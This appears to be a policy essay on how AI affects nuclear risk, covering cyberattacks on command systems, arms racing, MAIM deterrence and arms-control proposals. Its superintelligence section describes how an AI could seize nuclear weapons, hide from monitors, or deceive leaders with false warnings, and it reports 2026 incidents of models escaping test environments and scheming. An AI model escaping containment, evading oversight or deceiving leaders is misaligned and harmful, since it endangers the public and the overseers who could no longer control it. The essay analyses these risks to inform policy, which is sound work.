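A hacker who got into a nuclear command network could stop orders from reaching the forces, blind the warning sensors, or make them show an attack that isn't happening. Trinkunas and Lin say cyberattacks could cut off nuclear forces or degrade the information they receive "at least in principle". The Stuxnet virus, discovered in 2010 and allegedly created by the United States and Israel, physically damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. The United States has acknowledged using cyber operations during its 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities and against Venezuela in January 2026. Neither country had nuclear weapons, so these cases are better evidence of what the United States can do to a weaker opponent than of how vulnerable Russian or Chinese nuclear command is.

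AI can help an attacker search large amounts of code for flaws, write programs that exploit them and try many ways in at once. Foreign Policy expects armed forces to adopt AI agents for offensive cyber operations over the next few years. The incidents of summer 2026, in which models broke out of their test environments, make this easy to believe. A model that can get out of a test environment built to contain it can probably also help a skilled team get into an ordinary network. A classified network with no connection to the internet is much harder to reach, and the incidents don't show that a model could reach one. Someone might first have to tamper with a spare part or a software update.

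Defenders can use the same tools, and they can examine their own code without breaking in. Scharre and Depp say the Pentagon's work on AI for nuclear command continues in several areas, including cybersecurity. The Federation of American Scientists lists searching for software flaws among the lower-risk uses of AI that governments should try first. In a RAND report on future warfare, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) treat cyber offence against cyber defence as one of four contests that AI could reshape. They advise the US military to use AI to make its networks more resilient.

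A rough calculation shows that AI favours the defender only if the defender repairs nearly all flaws before an attacker finds them. Suppose a system has 20 unknown flaws and an attacker's AI has a 50% chance of finding each one. If the defender does nothing, the attacker is almost certain to find at least one. If the defender's AI has a 90% chance of having already found and repaired each flaw, the attacker's chance falls only to 64%, because one remaining flaw is enough. At 99%, it falls to about 10%. Technicians also can't patch a nuclear system as readily as a phone, because the patch itself might break something.

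The age of nuclear equipment gives it some protection. Trinkunas and Lin argue that old hardwired systems, isolated from other networks, worked well throughout the Cold War and that there is arguably no need to improve on them. But the United States is replacing much of its nuclear command equipment, and the Federation's report says that proposals to include commercial systems raise new questions about reliability. New equipment is easier to monitor and repair, but it may share components, and therefore flaws, with millions of civilian machines.

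Even an intrusion that does no damage could make a crisis worse. Spying on an opponent's network can reassure a government that no attack is coming, which Trinkunas and Lin count as a benefit. But the opponent may discover the intrusion and be unable to tell whether the intruder was only reading messages or also planning to block them. A government that fears losing contact with its forces may take the same risky precautions as one that fears losing its missiles, even if no hacker has entered its network.

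The risk is therefore immediate if fear of an attack is enough to make it so, but less clearly immediate if it depends on a demonstrated ability to carry one out. The public record contains no successful attack on a nuclear-armed state's command system, though a government that had carried out or suffered one would have good reason to keep it secret.

### Designing and spreading nuclear weapons

In his essay for the Federation of American Scientists, Austin Long thinks AI could speed up the design of nuclear weapons much as it speeds up the design of drugs. The software needs data on how weapons perform, and the United States has the most, from its many nuclear tests and decades of computer simulation. Russia, Britain and France might benefit too. Long concludes that "the rich will get richer", while states without such data gain little. AI would therefore do little to help new countries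 get the bomb.

China is a possible exception. It can afford the computers and modelling but has carried out far fewer nuclear tests than the United States or Russia. Long thinks it could improve its designs very quickly if it obtained more data or resumed full-scale testing. A nuclear test would be hard to hide, so other governments would probably get some warning.

AI companies have a different worry, that their models could give users dangerous nuclear knowledge. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration since 2024 to find out whether its models could do this, and in 2025 the two announced a filter that separates worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones. Anthropic reasons that the physics behind nuclear power stations can also help build weapons, so a model that is good at that physics may also help with weapons.

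The two positions are compatible because they concern different users. Long asks whether AI will change what states can build, while a company has to consider what one of its many users might learn. The company cannot easily check this on its own, because the facts are secret and the people who know which ones are dangerous work for the government.

For most would-be bomb makers, knowledge is not the main obstacle. In an essay in the same report, Ankit Panda points out that there was never a single "secret" of the bomb. Only enriched uranium and plutonium are suitable materials, and inspectors concentrate on tracking them. A chatbot cannot supply either, but it might help engineers run centrifuges better or hide what they are buying. Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026), in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, would like a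 wider research programme to include a study of how much current models would speed up that work.

Long thinks AI is unlikely to change how nuclear weapons spread, judging the risk by which states have test data and can invest in modelling. The companies test their models now because a released model has a very large number of users, and because it would make little sense to wait for proof of harm before putting a nuclear safeguard in place.

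### Arms racing

An arms race can make both sides feel less safe. One country invests in a weapon to protect itself, its rival sees a threat and invests more, and the first country then feels it has to catch up. Singer argues that AI makes this worse in three ways.

First, leaders seem to think that a small lead in AI could be decisive. In earlier races a country could be well behind and still be safe. Between 1908 and 1912 Britain launched 29 large warships and Germany 17, yet the German fleet remained a threat throughout the First World War. China has deterred the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads against 3,700, or 16% as many. Singer doubts that any leader would accept having only 16% of a rival's AI capability. Second, leaders may fear that a country that falls behind can never catch up, which is a bigger concern in the race to superintelligence.

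Third, nobody is sure how best to use AI. In earlier arms races, countries mostly tried to build as many ships or missiles as they could. With AI, they can focus on building the most advanced models or on using existing ones widely, so a country may worry that it has chosen the wrong priority.

AI is also hard to count, which makes miscalculation more likely. Satellites can photograph ships and missile silos, but outsiders can learn little about how well a rival's software would fight. Estimates of a rival's AI are likely to be worse than American estimates of Soviet weapons, which could be counted. In the 1950s Americans overestimated Soviet strength, believing in a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap", neither of which existed. Singer says these beliefs contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis.

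The evidence that a race is under way is largely what governments say about it. The current US National Security Strategy says AI "will decide the future", and China's latest five-year plan promises "extraordinary measures" to lead in it. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that was better than Americans had expected, commentators called it a "Sputnik moment". Participants in the Federation's roundtable noted that the Pentagon describes its adoption of AI as a race. The evidence from spending is more mixed. Companies are investing more than $400 billion in data centres, compared with less than $50 billion for the Manhattan Project, but they are mostly competing for customers. Scharre doubts that the United States and China are in an arms race measured by military spending, because AI takes up barely 1% of the Pentagon's budget. He sees a race to adopt the technology instead.

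Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, describe how such a race could do harm with existing AI or AI that developers clearly know how to build. Competition could make governments less willing to cooperate and more likely to skip safety precautions and build autonomous weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call this a *risk factor*, meaning something that makes a catastrophe more likely without being one itself.

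The link to nuclear war is less direct than Singer's comparison with warships suggests. A lead in AI threatens China's 600 warheads only if it helps the United States find them, stop them in flight or cut them off from their commanders, and each of these is a separate technical problem with its own evidence. Racing also affects how carefully armies solve these problems, because a government that thinks it is losing has less patience for testing. Singer, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen would call the race an immediate risk because it has already begun. An analyst who counts the steps between a new data centre and a nuclear launch would consider the risk much more distant.

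## AGI, superintelligence and nuclear war

People who warn about superintelligence and nuclear war may be making any of three claims: that an AI pursuing its own aims could seize nuclear weapons or set them off, that it could manipulate people into using them, or that states could fight over who builds the most powerful AI first. The first two risks depend on what an AI can do and would try to do, but the third depends on what governments believe, so a war could start even if no country ever builds such an AI.

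### What an AI would have to do

| Step | Seizing or triggering the weapons | Manipulating people into using them | What is disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | The AI pursues a goal that nuclear use would serve | The same, though a person could also give it the goal | Whether training produces such goals, and whether a nuclear war would serve them |
| Access | It gets into the systems that carry launch orders or act on them | It reaches leaders, or the reports and sensor data they trust | How well isolation protects nuclear networks, and how much AI shapes what leaders read |
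| Concealment | Nobody notices in time to cut it off | Nobody traces the false information in time | Whether people can monitor an AI more capable than they are |
| Final act | Weapons or crews respond to an order no leader gave | A leader gives a genuine order | Whether the safeguards would hold, and whether one deception could outweigh all other evidence |

The usual argument for the first step is that power and resources help with almost any goal, so an AI with badly chosen goals may learn to seek them. *Against racing to AGI* treats this as one of five separate catastrophic risks from AI. But nuclear war would be an odd way to gain power, because it would destroy the power stations and data centres that the AI runs on. An AI with the goal of surviving would have a strong reason to prevent a nuclear war, at least until it could manage without people, though it might still threaten to start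 one.

An AI that tries to seize control of nuclear weapons also has to defeat safeguards that governments built to stop rogue officers and foreign spies. An AI that manipulates leaders avoids most of those safeguards. If it convinces a president that an attack is coming, the president's order is authentic and the crews are right to obey it. The launch could then be prevented only if the president or an adviser doubts the warning, or if a second type of sensor fails to confirm it.

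An AI manipulating people into a nuclear crisis is much closer to the immediate risks than an AI seizing nuclear weapons. In 2016, a Pakistani defence minister made a nuclear threat because of a fake news story, with no AI trying to provoke him. The speculative part is that an AI would intend to provoke a crisis. A false report would be equally dangerous whether it came from a scheming superintelligence, a foreign intelligence service or a mistaken chatbot, although a superintelligence might keep adjusting its story until someone believed it.

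### RAND's two answers

RAND has looked at superintelligence and nuclear weapons twice. In 2018, Geist and Lohn concluded that superintelligence would make the role of nuclear security "trivial". They started from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that a superintelligence would either solve humanity's problems or destroy humanity, and that it might emerge within hours or minutes once machines could improve themselves. On this view, a benevolent superintelligence would prevent nuclear war, while nuclear strikes would be only one of many ways a hostile one could kill everyone.

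This is a reason for nuclear planners to leave superintelligence to others, but it has no bearing on how likely superintelligence is. It also depends on how fast AI improves. If machines took ten years to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, nuclear-armed governments would spend those years watching each other's progress, and nuclear security would matter a great deal.

The second study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, came out in May 2025. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician who were all sceptical about AI doom, tried to disprove their hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone by using nuclear war, pathogens or climate change,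 not whether it would try.

For the nuclear scenario, Vermeer supposes that an AI could somehow launch all the world's 12,000 or more warheads. People are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions to reach them all. Even fires in the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The result would be cataclysmic, but some people would probably survive. The team could not rule out extinction from pathogens or from extremely powerful greenhouse gases.

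Vermeer thinks an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the goal of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer also thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

The nuclear conclusion is mostly about how many people the weapons could kill. It is easy to misuse as reassurance about nuclear war, but "short of extinction" could still mean billions of deaths. An AI whose goal was only to start a war would not need everything on the list. It would not have to survive the war, and if it used deception, it would not have to control any weapons.

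RAND's report describes three ways AI might lead to nuclear use, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. A government could deliberately put AI into the decision chain. An AI could deceive leaders with political messages or manipulated technical data. Or an AI could take control without authorisation at some future time when safeguards were weak. The Sociable then summarises these as things that would all have to happen. If each had a 1% chance (an invented figure) and they were independent, the chance of all three would be one in a million, but the chance of at least one would be about 3%. RAND's list reads as separate routes, so the chance of at least one is the relevant figure.

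### A threat to sabotage AI projects

The best-known proposal for preventing a fight over superintelligence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), borrows from nuclear deterrence. It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the AI data company Scale AI.

They argue that a country racing towards superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or fails. If it loses control of the AI, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it might find every submarine and mobile launcher, or build a missile defence that no retaliation could get through. Its rivals would then survive only as long as it let them. They have good reason to stop the project first, and a government that knows this has less reason to start. The paper sets out a ladder of possible responses:

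1. Spy on the developers.
2. Secretly degrade the training of the AI.
3. Openly attack data centres or their power supply with cyber weapons.
4. Attack them physically.
5. Widen the conflict to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the world is already in this standoff, because sabotage is easier than protection. Burying a large data centre could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage it during construction. They expect physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to make the escalation ladder clear in advance, put big data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service.

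The nuclear danger is mainly in the last two steps. If China fired missiles at an American data centre, US warning crews would see missiles heading for the United States but could not tell whether the warheads were nuclear. Putting data centres in remote places would spare cities but might make this confusion worse, because missile silos are there too and an attack on a data centre could look like an attempt to disarm the United States.

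### Objections to racing and to sabotage

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that a race is dangerous but are unsure about MAIM. They first present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting, although both would do better if both cooperated. The table shows one country's payoffs and how Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise them. Only the order of the numbers is meant to matter.

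| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4, revised to 3 | 2, revised to 1 |

They lower the payoff for a two-sided race because such a race adds risks such as preventive war and leaves less time to calm crises or negotiate. They lower the payoff for racing alone because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. Rivals could steal the model or sabotage the project, and a small lead may give little military advantage.

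After these changes, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back. But a country that holds back while its rival races still gets 0 instead of 1, so the revised table alone does not show that restraint is safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no rival is certain to race, and that a country that races makes its rivals more likely to do so. Their case therefore depends on agreements that each side can check and enforce.

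Deterrence could hold a rival back too, but they see several ways it could end in nuclear use. AI may become so good at fixing software flaws that cyber sabotage stops working, leaving missiles as the only threat. If a rival starts hiding its work, a government might attack the wrong data centre. Deterrence also works only if everyone involved understands the threat, and in nuclear crises somebody has often failed to understand it. Better algorithms and training spread over many sites would eventually make large data centres less important, so the standoff would be temporary. They cannot say whether deterrence or a race carries the higher risk of nuclear escalation.

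Michael Mazarr of RAND raises a different objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which is that the threat is not credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of relevant targets without nuclear weapons, and that there is no clear point at which an AI project would justify an attack. The two objections are worse for MAIM in combination, because if a government does not believe the threat, it will keep building, and its rival must then back down or carry out an attack it had hoped never to make.

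Mazarr prefers mutual restraint and resilience, as do other RAND researchers. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled forces. The idea resembles a second-strike capability, because a country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack before it happens. Preparing against weapons that nobody has invented would be hard, but many of the preparations, such as protecting networks and power supplies, would be useful anyway.

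### A war over something that does not exist

A government deciding whether to attack a rival's AI project could reason roughly like this. Let *b* be its belief that the project would bring the rival lasting domination, *s* the chance that an attack would stop the project, *L* the loss from being dominated, and *C* the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. An attack looks worthwhile if

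b × s × L > C

The formula includes only the government's belief about whether superintelligence is possible, not whether it is. If *b* is 20% and *s* is 50%, the government would attack if it expected the cost, *C*, to be less than a tenth of the loss, *L*. Against a nuclear-armed rival, *C* is enormous, which is the main reason to expect restraint. But a leader who thinks domination would mean the end of the country may consider *L* enormous too.

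*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND paper, also emphasizes the role of belief. In a passage quoted by the newsletter Import AI, it finds preventive attack most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Government advisers who tell leaders how powerful AI may become could therefore make them more willing to attack.

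History offers some support. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In both cases, the rival was still developing nuclear weapons or had only just acquired them. Neither attack happened. The United States did strike Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. These precedents suggest that fear can make leaders consider preventive war, and that they are far more likely to go through with it against a weaker country.

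Fear can also do harm without a deliberate preventive attack. Edward Geist made this point about AI in general in a 2018 article published by the World Economic Forum. He wrote that people might start a war because they think they will lose if they hesitate, even though humans remain in control throughout. A government that discovers a hacker in its AI laboratory could retaliate against the wrong country, or mistake espionage for the start of something larger.

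Peter W. Singer accepts in AI Frontiers that the fear of falling permanently behind adds to insecurity whether or not it is justified. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) presents conflicting views on whether the period just before AGI or the race itself is more dangerous, and on whether AGI would change the nuclear balance at all.

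### Is it still science fiction?

In 2018, Geist and Lohn wrote that most AI experts did not seem to consider superintelligence imminent or inevitable. Predicted timelines have since become much shorter. By mid-2025, according to *Against racing to AGI*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had written that AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields could arrive "as early as 2026", and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had put human-level AI "probably three to five years away". The national security practitioners surveyed in 2026 gave a median date of 2032.

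Company leaders have a commercial interest in sounding confident. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define AGI as AI that matches the best humans at every kind of cognitive work, and no AI does so in December 2026. But AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics, programming and science that it is no longer reasonable to call AGI science fiction merely because machines cannot think well enough. For anyone who accepts the forecasts, AGI itself has moved from speculative to distant or closer.

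The forecasts are much less useful for judging whether an AI would seize nuclear weapons, because they cover what an AI could do and not whether it would have a reason to do it. The behavior of AI agents is better evidence. In the incidents of summer 2026, models broke out of their test environments, and Vermeer notes that developers have observed a capacity for scheming and deception. Such cases show that software does not always do what its developers intend.

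They do not show that any model has a lasting goal of gaining power. An agent may break a rule because it blocks the task, and have no reason to break it again once the task is done. This could still be dangerous in a system connected to weapons, but it is weak evidence for the long-term, hidden planning that a seizure would require.

The incidents also do not show that an AI could get into an isolated nuclear network, let alone produce an order that crews would accept. No public evidence shows an AI doing either.

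The Federation of American Scientists expects many nuclear-related uses of AI to be specialised, classified or "air-gapped", meaning cut off from other networks. An air gap keeps an outside AI away from the system, but it does not restrain a model that the military has installed inside, which can do whatever its permissions allow. It also does not stop false information from reaching a president through a briefing. The Federation's roundtable warned analysts against sliding too quickly from support tools to fully agentic systems. A program that summarises maintenance records inside an isolated network is very different from an agent that can send orders.

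### Does this subject get too much attention?

Singer thinks the attention given to the fear that AI will launch nuclear weapons leads researchers and policymakers to neglect more realistic threats. He lists funders of research on how readily AI would start nuclear wars, including the US Departments of Energy and Defense, Anthropic, the MacArthur Foundation and the Future of Life Institute. He also notes that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moved its Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026, partly because of AI in nuclear decision-making. The clock stood at 12 minutes to midnight after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

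*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, calls the analogy between AI and a sudden nuclear attack misleadingly simple. It warns that the analogy could reproduce the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous dynamics of the nuclear arms race. On this view, loose talk about a speculative danger helps to create an immediate one, because leaders who hear that whoever builds superintelligence first will rule the world may decide that they have to race.

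Singer's funding list is good evidence that the topic attracts money, but it does not show that the money would otherwise have gone to the dangers he considers more realistic. Some of the research he criticises, such as the simulated crises, is also useful for studying bad advice to leaders.

People who want superintelligence to get more attention can accept that seizure is improbable. They argue that such a severe outcome deserves work even if it is unlikely, and that there may be little time to react. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. If this made AI progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would take a year. Governments that waited for clear proof of danger might then have only months to agree on rules, and it might be impossible to regain control of an AI once it was lost.

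Hendrycks and colleagues compare an AI race with the first nuclear test. Some Manhattan Project scientists feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. The test went ahead because calculations put the risk below that. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in such a race would accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI because they considered defeat worse.

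The Manhattan Project's scientists could work from known physics, but nobody can do a comparable calculation for superintelligence. Estimates of "p(doom)", the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, are personal guesses, and people disagree on what counts as doom. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's estimate is 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". With a range this wide, the severity argument can justify some research and precaution, but we cannot use it to work out how much.

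Vermeer's recommendations do not depend on a good estimate of the extinction risk. He opposes shutting down AI development to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe, because people value AI's benefits. But he thinks even people who doubt the extinction risk should support AI safety research, since it also reduces smaller, more certain harms. He would cut the number of nuclear weapons too, leaving fewer for an AI or a frightened government to use.

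## How the sorting changes priorities

Governments have limited money for nuclear safety, and their diplomats can negotiate only a few issues at once. An official who considers AI false alarms an immediate risk may fund tests this year, but may leave a distant risk to researchers and early talks, and a speculative one to universities.

Governments sometimes write risk categories into law. The European Union's AI Act sorts civilian uses of AI by risk and gives companies heavier duties for the riskier ones. Su and colleagues suggest that governments could similarly set higher standards for AI in nuclear systems. How a risk is categorized can also determine which office is responsible for it. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), China's Foreign Ministry has given AI to the department that handles nuclear arms control, while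 the United States has no single equivalent.

### A formula for comparing measures

A rough formula for the value of a measure is

V = (p × S × r) / C

where p is the probability of the harm over some period, S its severity, r the share of the risk that the measure removes, and C the cost.

Suppose two measures cost the same and address equally severe harms (all the numbers here are invented). Measure A removes 10% of a 1% risk. Measure B removes half of a different risk, which one expert puts at 0.01% and another at 1%. The table shows how much each measure lowers the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points.

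| Measure | If the first expert is right | If the second expert is right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.005 | 0.5 |

Measure A is 20 times better than B on the first expert's estimate, but B is five times better on the second's. The two are equally good when the probability of the disputed risk is 0.2%, because half of that is 0.1 percentage points.

An official who can't tell which expert is right can average the two estimates, weighting each by its chance of being right. If the second expert has a 19% chance of being right, the average is already about 0.2%. The official can therefore reasonably choose B while thinking the second expert is probably wrong. Unfortunately, this method also gives exaggerated estimates more influence. If the second expert had said 10% instead of 1%, a 2% chance of being right would have been enough to produce the same average.

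Cost matters just as much. If B cost a hundredth as much as A, the break-even probability would fall to 0.002%, and even the first expert would choose B.

Actual estimates are scarce. In the 2024 forecasting study, the median nuclear specialist thought an agreement on AI in nuclear command would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20%. That is an estimate of r, but the study includes no estimate of the agreement's cost. The formula is probably more useful for finding which number two people disagree about than for ranking real measures.

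### Timing, old equipment and lasting mistakes

The formula leaves out how long a measure takes to prepare. Suppose a treaty needs 15 years of negotiation and the risk is spread evenly over the next 20 years. The treaty can help only in the last quarter of that period. If the risk begins only in year 15, the treaty can cover all of it, but only if diplomats start now. A distant risk can therefore need earlier work than an immediate one that engineers could fix in six months.

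Nuclear equipment also stays in service for a long time. Peter W. Singer, in AI Frontiers, calls the American command architecture "three-generations-old". The United States is now replacing it, and the Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) describes the move from analogue to digital systems as bringing both speed and new vulnerabilities. Engineers designing a digital system can include a way to disconnect an AI tool, or a record of everything it showed a commander. Adding these 20 years later would probably mean reopening contracts and retesting the whole system. Someone who thinks AI advisers are 15 years away therefore still has a reason to care about how systems are designed this decade.

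Lifting a ban on an autonomous weapon that proves unnecessary is much easier than negotiating away a weapon that already has crews, bases and political supporters. This favours early restrictions, but restrictions can also do lasting harm. If a ban on AI in early warning kept an older system with more false alarms in service, one of those alarms could start a war before anyone lifted the ban.

Finally, some measures help no matter which expert is right. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. That would give a president more time to question a false warning, whether it came from a neural network, a hacker or an ordinary computer fault. Suppose the example above also included a measure C, at the same cost, that removed 10% of both risks. It would lower the chance of catastrophe by about 0.1 percentage points on the first expert's estimate and 0.2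 on the second's. Both experts should prefer C to A, although the second would still choose B.

Such measures have drawbacks, though. A government with vulnerable missiles may see prompt retaliation as its main protection and would want something in return for giving it up.

### What each proposal assumes

| Measure | Main danger it addresses | Placement it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe reviews | Accidents and errors in a country's own nuclear systems | Immediate |
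| Special tests for nuclear AI | False warnings and bad advice | Immediate, or soon to be |
| Pledges of human control | Automated launch | Any, if the pledge is cheap enough |
| Limits on hypersonic missiles | Too little time to decide | Immediate |
| Confidence-building measures | Accidents that look like attacks | Immediate |
| Slowing the most advanced AI | Loss of control and a race to superintelligence | Close enough to justify a high cost now |

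Fail-safe reviews are independent, periodic checks for ways that nuclear weapons could go off by accident, through a misunderstanding or without authorization. The United States began one in 2022. Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to carry out reviews that cover AI. Williams argues that AI casts doubt on three assumptions that older reviews could make: that systems mostly behave as designed, that human judgement stays central and that engineers can test the technology adequately.

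A government can review its own systems without a rival's agreement, so a review is one of the easier measures to start. But the government cannot fix a rival's software this way, and outsiders will probably never see most of the results.

Testing needs more preparation. At the workshop behind Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025), participants knew of no process or metrics for judging proposals to add AI to nuclear command. After its 2026 roundtable, the Federation of American Scientists published a menu of five policy options, which it offered for discussion and not as the agreed view of the participants:

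1. Set explicit limits on AI in nuclear decisions, including no authority to launch.
2. Build a testing regime specifically for nuclear-related AI.
3. Start with lower-risk uses, such as maintenance, and stop these tools from drifting into more sensitive work.
4. Create channels through which government, AI developers, laboratories and military operators can share information and report incidents.
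5. Build norms and confidence step by step instead of waiting for one large institution.

Most of these options are for people who expect agencies to buy nuclear-related AI soon. The tests in the second option would cover false alarms, deliberate deception by an enemy, and "model drift", in which a model's performance changes over time, for example because new data no longer resemble its training data. The people who use the software may need checks too. In an essay for the same report, Ankit Panda suggests expanding the US programme that vets nuclear personnel, because there are public reports of people behaving differently after using AI systems.

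The Federation calls steps like these "no-regrets", which seems mostly right for testing. If AI never plays a large part in nuclear command, the government will have wasted some money. But a weak test could do harm if officers trusted a system more because it had passed.

#### Limits on hypersonic missiles

Singer considers regulating hypersonic missiles more practical than "chasing science fiction" about AI launching nuclear weapons. The missiles already exist, so the risk they pose seems to be a high priority.

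The formula gives a less favourable result for a ban on gliders. Tracy and Wright's calculations suggest that gliders barely shorten warning over intercontinental distances for a country with good satellites, so a ban would give leaders few extra minutes. The United States, Russia and China would also have to give up weapons they have already paid for. The ban therefore has a low r and a high C, even if p is fairly high. A limit on placing fast missiles of any kind close to a rival's capital might give leaders more time.

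Singer also proposes improving defences, to weaken the incentives for arms racing, and teaching political and military leaders what AI can and cannot do. Teaching them would be much cheaper than limiting missiles. Su and colleagues also want training for officials, including on how to recognise AI-generated content, and point to the fakes that spread during the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025.

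#### Confidence-building measures

Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread one another. A Cold War example is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for American and Soviet ships and aircraft operating near each other. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" modeled on it, with a forum where governments could share information about military systems that use machine learning.

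Su and colleagues would likewise consider regulating how armed forces use AI instead of banning the technology. Their examples of potentially destabilising activities include an Australian, British and American test of AI that processes sonar data to track Chinese submarines. Another example is a Chinese satellite, believed to carry AI processors, that photographed the naval base at Norfolk, Virginia.

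Rules of this kind are easier to apply to a drone ship that sails too close than to a sonar program, because the other navy can see the ship but may never find out which algorithm is sorting the sonar data.

#### Slowing the most advanced AI

*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, urged the two countries to discuss limiting the speed of frontier AI development. This proposal's priority depends more than any other's on whether the risk is classed as immediate, distant or speculative. It may seem urgent to someone who expects superintelligence within a few years, but someone who doubts that superintelligence is possible sees only the drawbacks, which could include delayed medicines and slower economic growth.

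### Washington, Beijing and the United Nations

In September 2026, Brookings published *Advancing human control of military AI*, with proposals by an American and a Chinese expert. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants the United States and China to give only humans the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the victim might be unable to tell whether the other government had ordered the attack.

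Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes banning autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems and prohibiting AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons. Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same term for very different amounts of automation.

Agreeing on a definition would be hard. Su and colleagues report that in talks on autonomous weapons, the United States has preferred to speak of human judgement rather than control, while Russia has objected to any discussion of "meaningful" control. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* favours either "meaningful human control" or "appropriate levels of human judgment", because both phrases draw attention to what the person is supposed to do. Neither phrase specifies how many minutes a president needs or how much of the briefing software may write.

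Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental or unauthorised. It would be cheap, but it helps only if the other side answers. Chinese officials refused American calls after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. An automated cyber exchange could be over long before then.

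AsiaOne reported on 17 September that neither government had publicly endorsed these proposals. Later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, considers the agreement confidence-building rather than arms control, because it does not restrain either country's AI and has no way to verify or enforce compliance.

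The two governments also described the dialogue differently. The United States said it was about "Super Intelligence", while China referred to preventing the misuse of AI and keeping it under human control. If these descriptions reflect what each side wants to discuss, the negotiators may first have to agree on which risks to cover. In May, CNAS (2026) had recommended moving talks about AI in nuclear operations to working-level experts, who would be better placed than presidents to handle such details.

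At the United Nations, the countries most willing to act generally don't have nuclear weapons. At a conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, and warned about AI in command and early-warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). The declaration may add to the political pressure on them, but it doesn't bind them.

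UN talks on autonomous weapons have had a similar problem. Action has broad support, as Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* shows. But CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that November's talks produced only an agreement to keep talking, after opposition from large arms producers including the United States and Russia. The Arms Control Association says negotiators have focused much less on nuclear risks than on whether the weapons would break the laws of war.

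Su and colleagues suggest a smaller step, a UN study of which AI-related nuclear risks governments consider most important. It would not restrain anyone, but it could show how governments outside the United States sort the risks, which the expert surveys mostly do not show.

### Are launch pledges only symbolic?

Singer wants governments to stop pursuing "purely symbolic measures" to keep AI away from nuclear weapons. Singer considers both p and r in the formula close to zero, because leaders would never hand over the launch decision anyway.

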